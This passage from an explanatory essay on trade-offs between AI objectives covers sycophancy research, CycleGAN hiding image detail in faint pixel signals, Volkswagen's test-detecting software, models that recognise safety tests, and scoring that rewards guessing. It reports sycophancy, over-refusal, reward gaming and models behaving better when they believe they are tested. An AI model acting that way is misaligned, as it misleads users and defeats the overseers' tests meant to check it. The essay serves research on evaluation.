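| Average | −6.3 points | −5.9 points |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones, so Shi and colleagues conclude that warmth is not the root cause. They attribute the damage to distribution shift, meaning that the conversations differ too much from the test questions. If they are right, this is a case of interference.

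This is good evidence that some of the loss in small models is unrelated to tone, but it doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models kept their accuracy after cold training. Shi and colleagues also trained on almost ten times as many conversations, so ordinary fine-tuning could do more damage. They tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions, which give a model less room to soften an answer than free text does.

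In a second experiment in the same study, warmth seemed to account for more of the loss in accuracy. Shi and colleagues built a set of 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. Every reply was warm in one version, while in the other the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

With the all-warm version, the models stayed within 3 points of their original accuracy on the three question sets in the table. But their scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise presents as true. All three models scored higher on MASK with the mixed-tone version. The two versions used the same prompts, so tone is the most likely reason for the difference.

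MASK contains only 125 questions, though, and its scores can change for other reasons. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B's score rose by more than 30 points whether the replies were warm or not.

Shi and colleagues did not clearly reproduce the effect of sadness. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions, the warm models did not consistently lose more accuracy than the original models.

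In their tests of instructions to be warm, the effect on accuracy depended on the model and the task. A general instruction to be warm reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same instruction raised Llama-3.1-8B's math score from 39.0% to 64.6%, possibly because a detailed prompt helps it reason, but halved its medical reasoning score. GPT-4o-mini did best on TriviaQA when instructed to reserve warmth for emotional content.

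Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than either title suggests. Warmth training can make models less accurate, especially when a user insists on something false, but part of the loss on plain factual questions may come from fine-tuning of any kind.

### Why warmth and accuracy come apart

#### Kind people often avoid contradiction

People who want to be kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting someone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this association from human text, so training them to use kinder language also makes them more likely to agree with users.

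Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its warm replies and 10% of its neutral ones. If training raises the share of warm replies from 50% to 90%, the model will agree with the mistake in 28% of all replies, up from 20%, even though nobody rewarded agreement. This is an example of the covariance law applied to an objective that has no score.

If this explanation is right, training should be able to weaken the association. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports some success. Models fine-tuned with disagreeable personas became warmer and safer than the originals. In three of the four models, the internal directions representing warmth and compliance were less aligned than after ordinary warmth training. But the study concerns compliance with unsafe requests, and correcting a user's factual mistake may be a different problem.

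#### Raters often prefer agreement

A second explanation is that people reward agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which replies that matched a user's stated view often earned higher ratings, and training on those ratings could make a model less truthful.

Users also seem to like being told that they behaved well. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the user in 51% of cases where a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. In experiments with 2,405 participants, people preferred the sycophantic models, but a single conversation with one made them less willing to apologise or repair a relationship.

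ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that the researchers also made the tone of the replies more neutral while keeping the content the same, and this made no difference. The replies changed people's minds by endorsing their actions. A developer who removed the warmth but kept the endorsement would therefore not solve the problem.

#### Where in training sycophancy appears

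If human text is the source, sycophancy should appear before anybody trains a model on ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, checked this with 13 versions of models from five families, from the pretrained base model to the released assistant. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the claim moved it:

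lead = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The claim can change the answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, while another gives them 50% and 25%. Their leads, measured as the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities, are about 2.1 and 0.7. A push of 1 changes the second model's answer but not the first's, although the claim moved both by the same amount. Counting changed answers therefore makes a confident model look more independent than it is.

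Every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training kept this ranking of sources almost unchanged but made the models much more confident. This kind of deference seems to come from pretraining.

Giving in during a conversation has a different origin. When a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. The released assistants dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

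Training on ratings can't be the only cause of capitulation. In Tülu-3, an openly documented model, capitulation was highest after fine-tuning on sample conversations, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo-2, it increased at every training stage. The details of each developer's training seem to matter more than whether preferences are used. These results come mainly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which gave single-letter answers and faced only one objection.

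#### Kindness against candour

Kindness and candour sometimes conflict. In a typical case, a friend has baked an awful cake and asks what you think of it. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025) describes work at Harvard's Kempner Institute on how language models handle such cases. The work uses a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues published in 2020.

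Each possible remark has an informational value (what it conveys about the cake), a social value (how it makes the friend feel) and a presentational value (how it makes the speaker appear). The speaker weighs the three:

total value = ω_inf × informational + ω_soc × social + ω_pre × presentational

The probability of a remark is proportional to e^(α × total value), where α sets how reliably the speaker picks the remark with the highest total value. The parameter φ describes the impression the speaker wants to give, from purely kind at 0 to purely informative at 1.

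An invented example leaves out the presentational value and sets α to 10. The last three columns show how likely each remark is under different weights on information and kindness.

| Remark | Information | Kindness | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's terrible" | 1 | 0 | 89% | 15% | under 1% |
| "It's not amazing" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 11% | 69% | 5% |
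| "It's amazing" | 0 | 1 | under 1% | 15% | 95% |

The two objectives conflict because no remark is best for both. But "not amazing" largely satisfies both, and Yoon and colleagues found that people who wanted to be both informative and kind tended to choose indirect remarks like this.

The Kempner researchers fitted the same weights to the choices of language models. By default, the reasoning versions of commercial models projected more concern for information than for kindness. When told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, every model family shifted to a pattern the researchers had predicted for sycophancy, with a strong concern for appearing kind but low weights on both information and the friend's actual feelings. People given similar goals shifted less.

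In a second study, the researchers trained two open models on two sets of preferences, using two training methods. The fitted weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model had a more lasting effect than the preference data or the method. This fits the view that pretraining matters. However, the weights only describe which remarks a model chooses and don't show that it has values of its own.

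Unlike in the cake example, a model can be both warm and accurate on most questions in the warmth study. It can comfort a sad user and still say that Hitler died in Berlin, so the extra errors on these questions are probably interference rather than a conflict between objectives. When a user has treated a friend badly and wants to hear otherwise, the truth itself may hurt, and gentle wording can only make it hurt less. Seeking approval conflicts with accuracy more often than being kind does, because some users will give even a kind correction a lower rating.

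### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Recent measurements disagree about whether sycophancy is declining. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests of 38 models in which a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 or begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for those released since mid-2025.

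In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. A Russian news report, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study that repeated the prompts from papers on 50 known quirks of language models. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared from newer models, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger.

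These studies test different behaviours, from agreeing with bad arithmetic to endorsing a user's conduct, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. Newer models may also change their answers less often only because they are more confident, as Yao and colleagues' measure suggests.

Developers' choices make some difference to how sycophantic a model is. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models. Doubao Seed 1.8, GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the most sycophantic, while GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 scored lower. Many models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work.

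*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that, in the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, though even updated models still showed both behaviours to a substantial degree. The improvement is consistent with OpenAI's promises after the rollback but doesn't show that those promises caused it. The researchers also tested the same programming interface twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. Developers can change a model without renaming it, so a published sycophancy score may describe a version nobody uses any more.

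## Meeting the test of both objectives without meeting both

A system can score well on two conflicting objectives without meeting both if the scores don't measure everything the objectives require. CycleGAN, an image translation method, met one of its objectives through a channel that nobody inspected. Volkswagen's diesel cars met each of two objectives only where someone checked it.

### Maps that contained the photographs

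*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduces CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style to another without matched pairs of examples. Such pairs are often expensive, and sometimes they don't exist. Nobody photographed the scenes that Monet painted, for example. CycleGAN trains two translators, G and F, together. For aerial photographs and maps, G turns a photograph x into a map, and F turns a map y into a photograph.

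One loss covers realism. A third network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a map is real:

realism loss = average of log D(y) + average of log(1 − D(G(x)))

Training adjusts D to raise this number and G to lower it, so G learns to make maps that D can't distinguish from real ones. A second loss of the same kind applies to the photographs that F makes.

Realism alone would allow G to answer every photograph with a convincing map of somewhere else. The cycle-consistency loss is there to prevent that, by comparing each image with the version that comes back after a round trip:

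cycle loss = average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

The bars stand for the total difference between the pixels of two images. Zhu and colleagues train on a weighted sum, the realism losses plus 10 times the cycle loss.

The two demands conflict for photographs and maps. A map leaves out roof colours and the positions of trees, so many photographs share one correct map, and no network, however large, could work out a roof's colour from that map. The method's assumption that every image has exactly one counterpart in the other style is therefore false here.

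Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, then used it to translate a new photograph into a map and back. The reconstructed photograph was nearly identical to the original, and even had the pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that area of the map looked solid grey. They saw the same thing with nearly every photograph and with other kinds of image. When they amplified the contrast within small areas of the map, they found a fine texture in regions that had looked empty, which a real map lacked.

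#### How a few grey levels can describe a roof

In an invented example, roofs come in four equally common colours, and a proper map draws them all in the same grey, level 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. The third column of the table gives the largest share of roof colours that F could recover. The fourth gives the largest share it could recover after random noise has shifted each grey by a whole number of levels between −3 and +3.

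| Greys that G uses for the four roofs | Appearance | Colours recovered | Colours recovered after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 for all | Normal | 25% | 25% |
| 199, 200, 201, 202 | Normal | 100% | 36% |
| 200, 207, 214, 221 | Visibly uneven | 100% | 100% |

The second row has the highest possible score for both realism and recovery. Although the objectives conflict, both measures can be satisfied at once because neither loss requires the recovered detail to come from the visible part of the map.

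A colour image has plenty of room for such a code. At 256 by 256 pixels, it contains 196,608 brightness values. If each value could take either of two neighbouring levels, together they would hold about 25 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

#### Testing for the code

To find out where the detail was, Chu and colleagues added random noise z to the maps and measured how much the recovered photographs changed:

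V = average of |F(G(x) + z) − F(G(x))|

Across 50 photographs, V came close to its maximum once the noise reached an amplitude of 3/256, or about three levels of brightness. A person wouldn't notice that change in the map, but it was enough to ruin the reconstruction. Saving the map as a JPEG also ruined the reconstruction, probably because JPEG compression discards fine variation that people can hardly see. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. F therefore relied mostly on faint differences between neighbouring pixels and much less on the visible roads and buildings.

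The researchers also pasted a tree into a field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, F produced a photograph with both trees. Each change spread well beyond its tree and didn't reliably produce a tree when added to a different map.

Training both translators together helps to explain how the code arose, because the cycle loss rewards any code that the two networks share. Chu and colleagues could make F produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint signal to almost any map. The signal they needed became weaker as training went on, so F had become more sensitive to such signals while G was learning to write the code.

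The discriminator might have detected the signal, but Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) point out in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that it is never given a real and a generated image of the same scene, which makes detection much harder. Zhu and colleagues had also asked people to pick the real image from a pair, but a difference of three grey levels wouldn't have helped them choose.

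The code took the place of correct translation. Bashkirova and colleagues translated frames from a video game into label maps, where each pixel's colour gives the type of object. In one frame the network labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet the recovered frame showed the car perfectly. The cycle loss should have penalised that mistake, but it hardly could because the car's appearance was stored in the faint signal.

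### Closing the channel or making it official

Bashkirova and colleagues tried adding noise to the translated image during training. The last row of the roof table suggests that a code must be stronger to survive noise, which makes it easier for the discriminator to detect. They also tried a "guess" discriminator, which receives the original and recovered images in random order and has to identify which is which.

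To measure how much the networks still depended on a code, the researchers replaced every colour in a label map with the nearest colour from the official palette, which wipes out faint signals. They recorded how much the error in the recovered image rose. On the video game frames, the error rose by 27.4 with ordinary CycleGAN, 9.2 with noise and 11.4 with the guess discriminator.

The label maps improved much less. Average accuracy across object types rose from 22.6% to 24.0% with noise and 23.7% with the guess discriminator, while a network trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%. The researchers had also lowered the weight on the cycle loss in both defended versions, so part of the change may come from the lower weight rather than the defences. They report that lowering the weight without a defence gave unreliable translations. On aerial photographs, where they kept the weight unchanged,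 noise still cut the rise in error from 21.8 to 12.3.

The code also appeared in a test where the objectives didn't conflict. Two computer-generated actors performed the same actions, so each image had exactly one counterpart. Ordinary CycleGAN still relied on faint signals, an unnecessary shortcut that left both translators worse than they could have been. Training with noise at the same cycle weight reduced the translation error by about a third.

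#### A channel for the leftovers

Chu and colleagues suggested giving the networks a separate channel for the missing detail, so that they wouldn't have to put it in the picture. Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert (2026), in *DSA-CycleGAN*, tested this idea and several others on images of kidney tissue. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue with different dyes, which bring out different features. A network that has learned to outline glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, on one stain can outline them on another if CycleGAN first translates the images. The table gives average F1 scores for the outlines, where 1 means no missed areas and no false ones.

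| Method | Stains similar to the original | Stains very different from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 0.852 | 0.695 |
| Separate channel | 0.867 | 0.652 |
| Noise during training | 0.872 | 0.709 |
| DSA-CycleGAN | 0.856 | 0.730 |

The separate channel did the most harm when the stains were very different, which is where it should have been most useful. Nisar and colleagues think that features the outlining network needed went into the channel along with the leftover information. A pathologist glancing at the translated images might not have noticed the problem, because the images looked realistic under every method.

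DSA-CycleGAN, the paper's own method, compares how an outlining network responds to real and translated images, and adds the difference to the loss. It did best on the difficult stains. Pathologists drew the outlines that the test used as the correct answer, so the gain isn't merely circular. But training and testing both relied on networks that outline glomeruli, so a network with another task might benefit less.

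*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea of a separate channel further and deals with features that exist in only one of the two styles. Place names appear on maps but not in aerial photographs, yet CycleGAN can turn a map into a normal-looking photograph and then restore the right names. It also makes the opposite mistake of printing invented names on maps it draws from photographs, because the discriminator is trained on real maps, which have names.

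Their method works in four steps when it turns a map into a photograph and back:

1. A small network scores each internal feature of the map from 0 to 1 according to how far it lacks a counterpart in photographs.
2. The features that have a counterpart go into making the photograph.
3. The method adds faint noise to the photograph, to destroy any code.
4. The remaining features skip the photograph and go directly to the step that rebuilds the map.

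On French maps, 66.1% of StegoGAN's pixels closely matched the correct map, compared with 15.1% of CycleGAN's. In a medical test, the source scans showed only healthy brains, but 60% of the scans in the target style contained tumours. When the researchers translated scans of healthy brains, CycleGAN added tumour to about 22 in every 10,000 pixels, and StegoGAN to about one.

Wu and colleagues admit that deciding which features have no counterpart is partly a matter of judgement. A penalty keeps the set of such features small, and its weight needs careful tuning because they found that better-looking images came with more invented features. StegoGAN also changes the task by no longer requiring the photograph alone to contain everything needed to rebuild the map. That requirement was impossible to meet as intended, and openly dropping it is a large part of the solution.

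### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The Volkswagen case involved a similar conflict, but the company's own staff devised the workaround. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. The United States adopted much stricter NOx limits in 1998, and carmakers had to comply fully by model year 2007. Volkswagen was planning to launch a new range of diesel cars there at about the same time.

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes. Its plea agreement with the Justice Department includes a statement of facts that the company accepted as true. According to that statement, supervisors in engine development realised they couldn't design a diesel that would both meet the new limits and attract enough buyers.

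Lowering emissions had several drawbacks. The larger of the two engines cleaned its exhaust with AdBlue, a solution of urea and water. Using more of it would have required a bigger tank, which would have taken up boot space, and drivers would have had to visit a garage more often. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016) adds that weakening the emission controls on the road could improve performance and fuel economy.

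#### A test that the software could recognise

Regulators tested cars in a laboratory on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. Each car followed a published schedule of speeds. A fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars, but it also means every manufacturer knows exactly what the test will involve.

Volkswagen's software recognised the test schedule from inputs that included the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The car ran in a mode that met the limits during a test, and otherwise in a mode that made the emissions controls much less effective.

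Software that adjusts emissions controls to driving conditions can be legal. Manufacturers can use it to protect an engine from damage, for example, but they must describe and justify it when they apply for approval. The law bans a "defeat device", which weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason. Volkswagen did not disclose its software when it applied for approval.

In 2012 the smaller engine began to have hardware failures. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. To detect tests, the software also relied more on steering wheel movement, because the wheel stays still on a dynamometer. Volkswagen added this function to cars already on the road through software updates, and told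 customers and regulators that the updates were improvements.

#### Measuring on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the study that exposed the difference. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), with colleagues at West Virginia University, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. California's regulator tested two of the cars on its own dynamometer.

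Two of the cars, both Volkswagens with the smaller engine, emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of NOx on the road. The researchers measured the same pollutant as the official test, and the main difference was where they measured it.

Volkswagen's employees gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, such as driving patterns and technical faults. In August 2015 one of them, against his superiors' instructions, told California's regulator that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer. The EPA issued its notice the following month. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the total at about 590,000 cars, including larger-engine models that emitted up to nine times the limit.

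The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists penalties of $2.8 billion for the crimes and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Earlier settlements over the cars totaled $15.7 billion. Volkswagen also had to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of equipment used to detect its cheating.

### Two settings with a different score in each

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch between modes, but a learned system can develop such a switch without anyone designing it if its training scores one objective in one setting and a different objective in another.

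Suppose regulators score a car's emissions only in the laboratory, and drivers score its performance only on the road. The car can run in a clean mode (1.0 for emissions and 0.4 for performance), a powerful mode (0.1 and 1.0) or a compromise mode (0.7 and 0.7). These scores are invented, and a higher emissions score means a cleaner car.

| Behaviour | Emissions in the laboratory (scored) | Performance on the road (scored) | Total scored | Emissions on the road (not scored) | Performance in the laboratory (not scored) | Total of all four |
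|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean everywhere | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Powerful everywhere | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Compromise everywhere | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Clean in the laboratory, powerful on the road | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

The car that switches modes gets full marks because only one objective is scored in each setting, and the car can use the best mode for it. US nursing homes did something similar when they raised staffing around inspections. If both objectives were scored in both settings, switching would score 2.5, less than the 2.8 for a car that was always clean or always a compromise. The same mode would then be best in both settings, so telling them apart would bring no advantage.

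Recognition doesn't have to be perfect for switching to pay. If the car identifies either setting correctly with probability q, its expected score is

(0.1 + 0.9q) + (0.4 + 0.6q) = 0.5 + 1.5q

This is higher than 1.4, the best score without switching, when q exceeds 0.6. Random guessing gives a q of 0.5, so even a weak clue is enough. Better clues raise the score further.

Training can teach a language model to respond differently to different kinds of input, without an engineer programming it to do so. If developers score harm only on prompts that look dangerous, and helpfulness only on prompts that look ordinary, training pushes the model towards caution on the first kind and compliance on the second. It doesn't directly train the model to be careful with harmful requests phrased in ordinary language. o3's opposite answers to OpenAI's two pyrotechnics prompts fit this pattern.

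Training in one setting usually affects behaviour in others. Anthropic's early assistants, for example, carried their caution over from red-teaming prompts to harmless remarks. So a model doesn't automatically learn to behave differently in each setting. It is more likely to do so if the settings are easy to tell apart and training continues long enough for it to learn the difference.

### Language models that recognise tests

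Tests of language models often differ from ordinary use. The situation may be implausible, for example, or the temptation to misbehave too convenient. By 2025, developers were reporting that their models noticed these differences. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that models' written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test. They also found evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when they believed they were being tested.

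In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. It gave this as one reason safety testing before release had become harder.

A model could recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere, so recognition alone doesn't make a test result wrong. The finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research is more worrying because it links recognition to better behaviour. If that link holds in ordinary use, a good test result overstates how well the model will behave with users. It is hard to know by how much, partly because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

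The link also doesn't prove that training rewarded a switch like the one in the car example. Pretraining text includes many discussions of how people test AI systems, and a model could have learned from them how an AI is supposed to behave in a test. It might also treat an obviously artificial situation as a puzzle with an expected answer. Either would make the model behave differently in tests than in use.

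### Intent and outcome

The evidence of intent in the Volkswagen case is unusually direct. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software, which came from Audi, was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form. Other engineers objected that autumn. At a November meeting, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 two supervisors told engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain the software.

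The road measurements showed that the cars polluted far more than they did in the test, but not why. A faulty part could in principle have had the same effect, and Volkswagen's employees relied on that possibility when they answered regulators. Regulators established the cause only after repeated questions, further tests and an employee's admission.

The outcome is just as clear with CycleGAN, and no intent was involved. Chu and colleagues put "hide" and "cheat" in quotation marks, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, does the same with "hide" in its heading. The losses contain no term for secrecy. The discriminator penalises visible oddities, which keeps the signal faint, and the signal carries the detail because the cycle loss rewards recovering it. Gradient steps on those two losses are enough to produce such a signal, even if the networks don't represent an inspector or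 a rule.

The distinction affects which remedies can work. Fines and prosecutions may deter an engineer who can foresee them, but they have no effect on gradient descent. Testing under conditions that the original test left out helps in both cases, whether that means driving the car on a road or adding noise to the map.

Language models are harder to classify than CycleGAN because they can write about being in a test. Such writing is good evidence that a model recognises the test, but weaker evidence of a motive, because the model can learn to write this way from human text. Developers who find that a model behaves differently in tests and in use can first check whether training scored different objectives in the two settings. If it did, the scoring could explain the difference without a motive, and the developers would have to change the scoring even if the model had one.

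## How evaluations miss a trade-off and how to find it

An evaluation can miss a trade-off even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The tests may not measure the quality that declined. If they do, an average or a crude score may still hide the decline.

### Gaps that training and testing share

If developers test a model with the same kind of score they trained it on, the test won't measure what the training score left out. For example, OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update relied on much the same user approval as the new training signal.

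Suppose a model makes 10 false statements per 100 replies, and human judges notice 7 of them but miss the 3 that sound most authoritative. Training on their judgements then cuts the errors they notice from 7 to 1 but doubles the errors they miss from 3 to 6. In a test, the same judges would find 1 error instead of 7, although the true number has fallen only from 10 to 7. Testing more replies would make the judges' error rate more precise, but it would still leave out the errors they miss.

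Test questions can have the same problem. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training LLaMA-7B, an early language model from Meta, on preferences between replies. On questions like those in the training data, the methods did about equally well on factuality. On unfamiliar questions, the best methods were DPO, which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model, and KTO, which needs only a good-or-bad label for each reply. A third method, ORPO, was much less safe on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones. A developer who tested only on familiar material would have missed both differences.

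### Averages and small groups

Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 30% on questions about drug doses, which make up 5% of a test, and stays at 10% on everything else. The average error rate rises by 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point. If the error rate on the other questions instead falls by slightly more than one point, the average falls too.

An error rate measured on 1,000 questions is commonly off by about a point by chance, so a one-point rise means little. But on the 50 questions about doses, the model would make about 15 errors instead of 5, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The same data can reveal the loss if somebody thinks to check that group.

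Averages can also hide problems in the test itself. Janiak and colleagues used a language model as their judge and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 1,920 replies. Agreement was 81% overall, but 98.4% on safety and only 63.2% on conciseness. A reader who saw only the overall figure would have little reason to suspect that the conciseness scores are much less reliable.

#### Fairness gerrymandering

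Reporting results separately for every group can still miss a loss. In 2018, Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu described how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can pass a fairness test for each group but fail it where groups overlap. They called this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party.

Suppose that a lender receives the same number of applications from each of four groups. The table shows invented approval rates.

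| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 40 and over | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender's approval rates show no difference between women and men or between younger and older applicants, yet the lender approves younger women four times as often as younger men.

Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 20 groups when taken one at a time, but 59,048 groups in all when each characteristic can be yes, no or ignored. Many of these groups would contain too few people to measure.

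Kearns and colleagues proposed testing a large family of overlapping groups and using a second program to search for the one the classifier treats worst. They proved that this search is intractable in the worst case, so they relied on methods that usually work but might miss a group. Their measure also multiplies a group's disadvantage by its share of the population. A 30-point gap affecting 1% of applicants counts as only 0.3 points, so a classifier can pass while treating a small group badly.

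### Objectives tested one at a time

Separate scores for each objective don't show how many replies meet all of them. If 90% of a model's replies are accurate and 90% are safe, anywhere from 80% to 90% could be both. With five objectives at 90% each, as few as half of the replies might meet all five.

Janiak and colleagues measured five objectives: factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity (how much a model's replies to the same request vary) and proactivity (whether a refusal offers guidance or an alternative). But they scored factuality only on harmless prompts and proactivity only on harmful ones. No reply has all five scores, so the results can't show how often a reply met all five objectives.

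Separate tests may also never bring the objectives into conflict. For example, the models in the warmth study kept most of their benchmark scores but made more mistakes with sad users.

### Tests that are too coarse

Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to the right option on a multiple-choice question before an update and 55% afterwards. It picks the right option both times, so its score stays the same. But a user would now need much less pressure to change its answer.

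Merged scores lose information in a similar way. The overall safety score in Janiak and colleagues' comparison combines how often a model answers harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones and a broader rating of harmlessness. If the three count equally, the rate of answering harmful requests could fall by 10 percentage points and the rate of refusing harmless ones rise by 10 without changing the score. Janiak and colleagues also suspect that the win rates in earlier research, which record only how often a judge prefers one reply to another, partly reflected style or brevity rather than factual accuracy.

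### Scoring rules that reward guessing

The way a test scores uncertainty can also create a trade-off. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state confidently.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. Guessing a date gives it a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score, however unsure the model is.

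A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an error costs L points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, if

p > L / (1 + L)

| Probability of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 1 | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
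|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for that threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, uses the correct figure.

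#### Evidence from benchmarks and models

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies out of ten. An unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so Kalai and colleagues think WildBench may encourage guessing too.

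Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A low calibration error doesn't rule out invented answers, because a model that invented every answer and rated its confidence in each at 0% would have no calibration error.

Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to show how accuracy can favour the less reliable model. They asked the questions first as written and then with a statement that only right answers would earn credit.

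| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told that only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the questions as written, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. A penalty of 0.1 points per error would reverse the ranking. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini once the question included an instruction to guess, so its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge. Only about one in eleven of its extra answers was right, so abstaining had usually been sensible.

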